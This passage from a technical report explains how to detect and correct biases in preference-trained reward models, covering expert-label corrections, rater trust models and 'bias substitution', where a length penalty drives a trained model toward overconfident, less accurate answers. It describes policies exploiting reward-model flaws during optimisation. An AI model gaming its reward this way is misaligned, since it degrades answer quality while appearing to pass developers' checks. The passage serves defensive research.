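For the lavender pair, the gradient with respect to the margin is p, the model's predicted probability for the firm answer, minus the share of labels that answer received. The gradient is p − 0.73 with the raters' labels and p − 0.38 with the experts', so the correction is 0.35. Adding the correction to the raters' gradient gives p − 0.38, so training stops changing the margin when the model predicts 38%, which matches the experts' labels.

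The two weights have different effects. Frankel and colleagues prove that the expected error of the update is (1 − a) × B, where B is the difference between the raters' and the experts' expected gradients. Setting a = 1 removes the bias entirely, but the update can then be noisy, and beyond a certain point more raters' labels don't reduce the noise. The method therefore accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. With plenty of raters' labels, the best weight is

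a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where S is the part of the variance in the experts' gradients that the raters' gradients can't account for.

This compromise corrects large biases much better than small ones. Suppose a training batch has 16 expert labels on pairs like the lavender pair, and the experts' and raters' random errors are unrelated. The raters' 35-point bias gives a = 0.89, so the update removes most of it. On an evenly matched pair with a three-point bias, a is only about 0.05, so about 2.8 of the three points remain. Over many batches the noise partly averages out, but the remaining bias does not. Frankel and colleagues offer a variant that shrinks the remaining bias towards zero. A developer who mainly wants to remove bias could also keep a at 1.

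The method assumes that the expert-labelled pairs are a random sample from the same population as the rest. Suppose raters have a 35-point bias on conflict pairs and none elsewhere, and conflict pairs make up 20% of the data, so the average bias is 7 points. If half of the experts' pairs are conflict pairs because the developer looked for them, the estimated bias will be 17.5 points and the correction will be too large. Using pairs that an ensemble flagged as uncertain would also distort the estimate, unless the developer weights them to account for their chance of selection, as in the relabelling test.

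### What differences between raters can reveal

Developers who lack expert labels sometimes estimate each rater's reliability from the votes. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give rater k a trust value t_k and assume that

P(rater k picks B) = sigmoid(t_k × [r(B) − r(A)]).

The method learns the reward and each rater's trust value together. A positive value means the rater tends to agree with the learned reward, and a value near zero means the rater's votes look random. A negative value means the rater consistently votes the opposite way, so the method reverses those votes and learns from them.

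The votes don't determine which raters are voting backwards, because changing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The method resolves this by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust in every rater, so the majority sets the direction. In simulations with four raters, it found the right direction in all 200 runs when three were reliable and one voted backwards, and the wrong direction in all 200 runs when one was reliable and three voted backwards.

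A preference for assertive answers is harder to handle than backwards voting because it misleads a rater only on some pairs, which a single trust value can't represent. The closest simulated case was a rater who voted backwards at random 25% or 50% of the time, and the method gave this rater a trust value near zero or slightly above it. If most raters share the bias, those who prefer the careful lavender answer will contradict the learned reward on conflict pairs, so the method would probably give them lower trust values.

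A more suitable model would give each rater a separate bias, b_k, so that rater k picks B with probability

sigmoid(q(B) − q(A) + b_k × [c(B) − c(A)]).

If every rater has the same bias, the developer can't separate it from the real value of assertiveness using the votes alone, even when the developer knows who cast each vote.

If raters have different biases, their votes show how much the biases differ but not which raters are biased. Suppose half the raters have a bias of 1 toward assertive answers and half have none. The votes would look the same if assertiveness really were worth 1, the first group were unbiased, and the second group undervalued it. To choose between these explanations, the developer needs at least one rater whose judgment is known to be reliable for independent reasons, such as a horticulturist who judges the answers after they have all been rewritten in the same plain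 tone. The developer can then work out the other raters' biases from how their votes differ from that person's. This works only if the developer has recorded who cast each vote.

### When optimisation turns to another cue

Removing one cue from the reward can make another more influential. Suppose the careful lavender answer scores 1.0 and the firm answer scores 0.8, and the careful answer is longer because it explains the risk. If the starting model gives both equally often and β = 0.5, optimisation reduces the firm answer's share to 40%. If the developer subtracts 0.5 from the longer answer's score to correct a length bias, optimisation instead raises the firm answer's share to 65%, even though the developer adjusted only for length and not for tone.

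In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in real training runs. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a strong public reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token, or word fragment, in an answer. They tested three penalty settings, including no penalty, and ran each four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
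|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for predicting correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked. Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty probably caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy. A shift towards confidence is plausible because hedges take up words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But confidence rose by only 0.04, which seems too little to explain a 15-point drop in trivia accuracy. The shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning.

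Lamparth and colleagues call a correction successful if true quality improves and no other unwanted cue changes. If another cue changes and quality doesn't improve, they call it bias substitution. If quality falls and no other cue changes, they call it overcorrection. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed test set can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the test set stay the same, and only the language model that developers later optimise differs. The test results are therefore identical, but the outcomes differ because each language model produces a different mix of answers for optimisation to select from.

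Huang and colleagues' length correction illustrates the problem. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across the whole set of prompts. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original one. The correction by Fein and colleagues did better, reducing the average strength of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improving the selected answers for four of the five models. The Fein and Lamparth papers share three authors, so an independent test would be useful.

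Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. To rule it out, they recommend optimising at least two different language models against the corrected reward, through best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run. The developer should then measure the correctness of the answers as well as their length, confidence and agreement with the user, regardless of which of these three the correction targeted.

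### An order of work

A developer can start with the cheap tests and pay for experts only if the results justify it. The expert costs below assume 400 pairs, two experts per pair, and the same ranges of times and rates as the earlier relabelling estimate.

| Step | Approximate cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewrite answers to change one suspected cue at a time | A few hundred rewrites per cue, plus about $300 if three crowdworkers judge each of 100 pairs | Whether the cue deserves any reward |
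| 2. Add hedges, padding and wrong suggestions to questions with known answers | Computing time | Errors on subjects without checkable answers |
| 3. Have experts judge a random sample of ordinary pairs | $3,300 to $33,000 | Biases that the experts share, and rare cues |
| 4. Correct the score or retrain the reward model | Little for a regression or projection, more for retraining | Small biases, and cues that nobody has measured |
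| 5. Optimise against the corrected reward and check the new answers | Modest for best-of-n, more for reinforcement learning | Changes in cues that nobody has measured |

If rewriting a response to add the cue hardly changes its score, that cue is a low priority. If the score changes a lot, the expert sample can show whether the change is justified. A developer who can afford only the first two steps should still do the last one after any correction, by measuring quality on questions with known answers.

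Every step except the third begins with a list of suspected cues, which may be incomplete. Few developers would have thought to include resemblance to a particular language model's writing, which Fein and colleagues found correlated with the reward at 0.2 to 0.4 in some cases. The list-formatted answers that Eisenstein and colleagues noticed after reinforcement learning would also have been hard to predict, because the human labels showed no preference for them.

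A random expert sample includes errors from every cause, including causes nobody has identified. The developer can read the confident errors that the known cues don't explain, ask the experts why they rejected each answer, and test any new suspicion by rewriting other answers. Reading the highest-scoring answers from best-of-n sampling alongside ordinary ones also helps, because optimisation makes rare features more common if the reward model favours them. A cue that appears in 1% of answers would occur in only about eight of the 800 answers in the expert sample, too few to stand out. But if the reward model scores answers with that cue above all others, choosing the best of 16 would raise their share of the output to about 15%.
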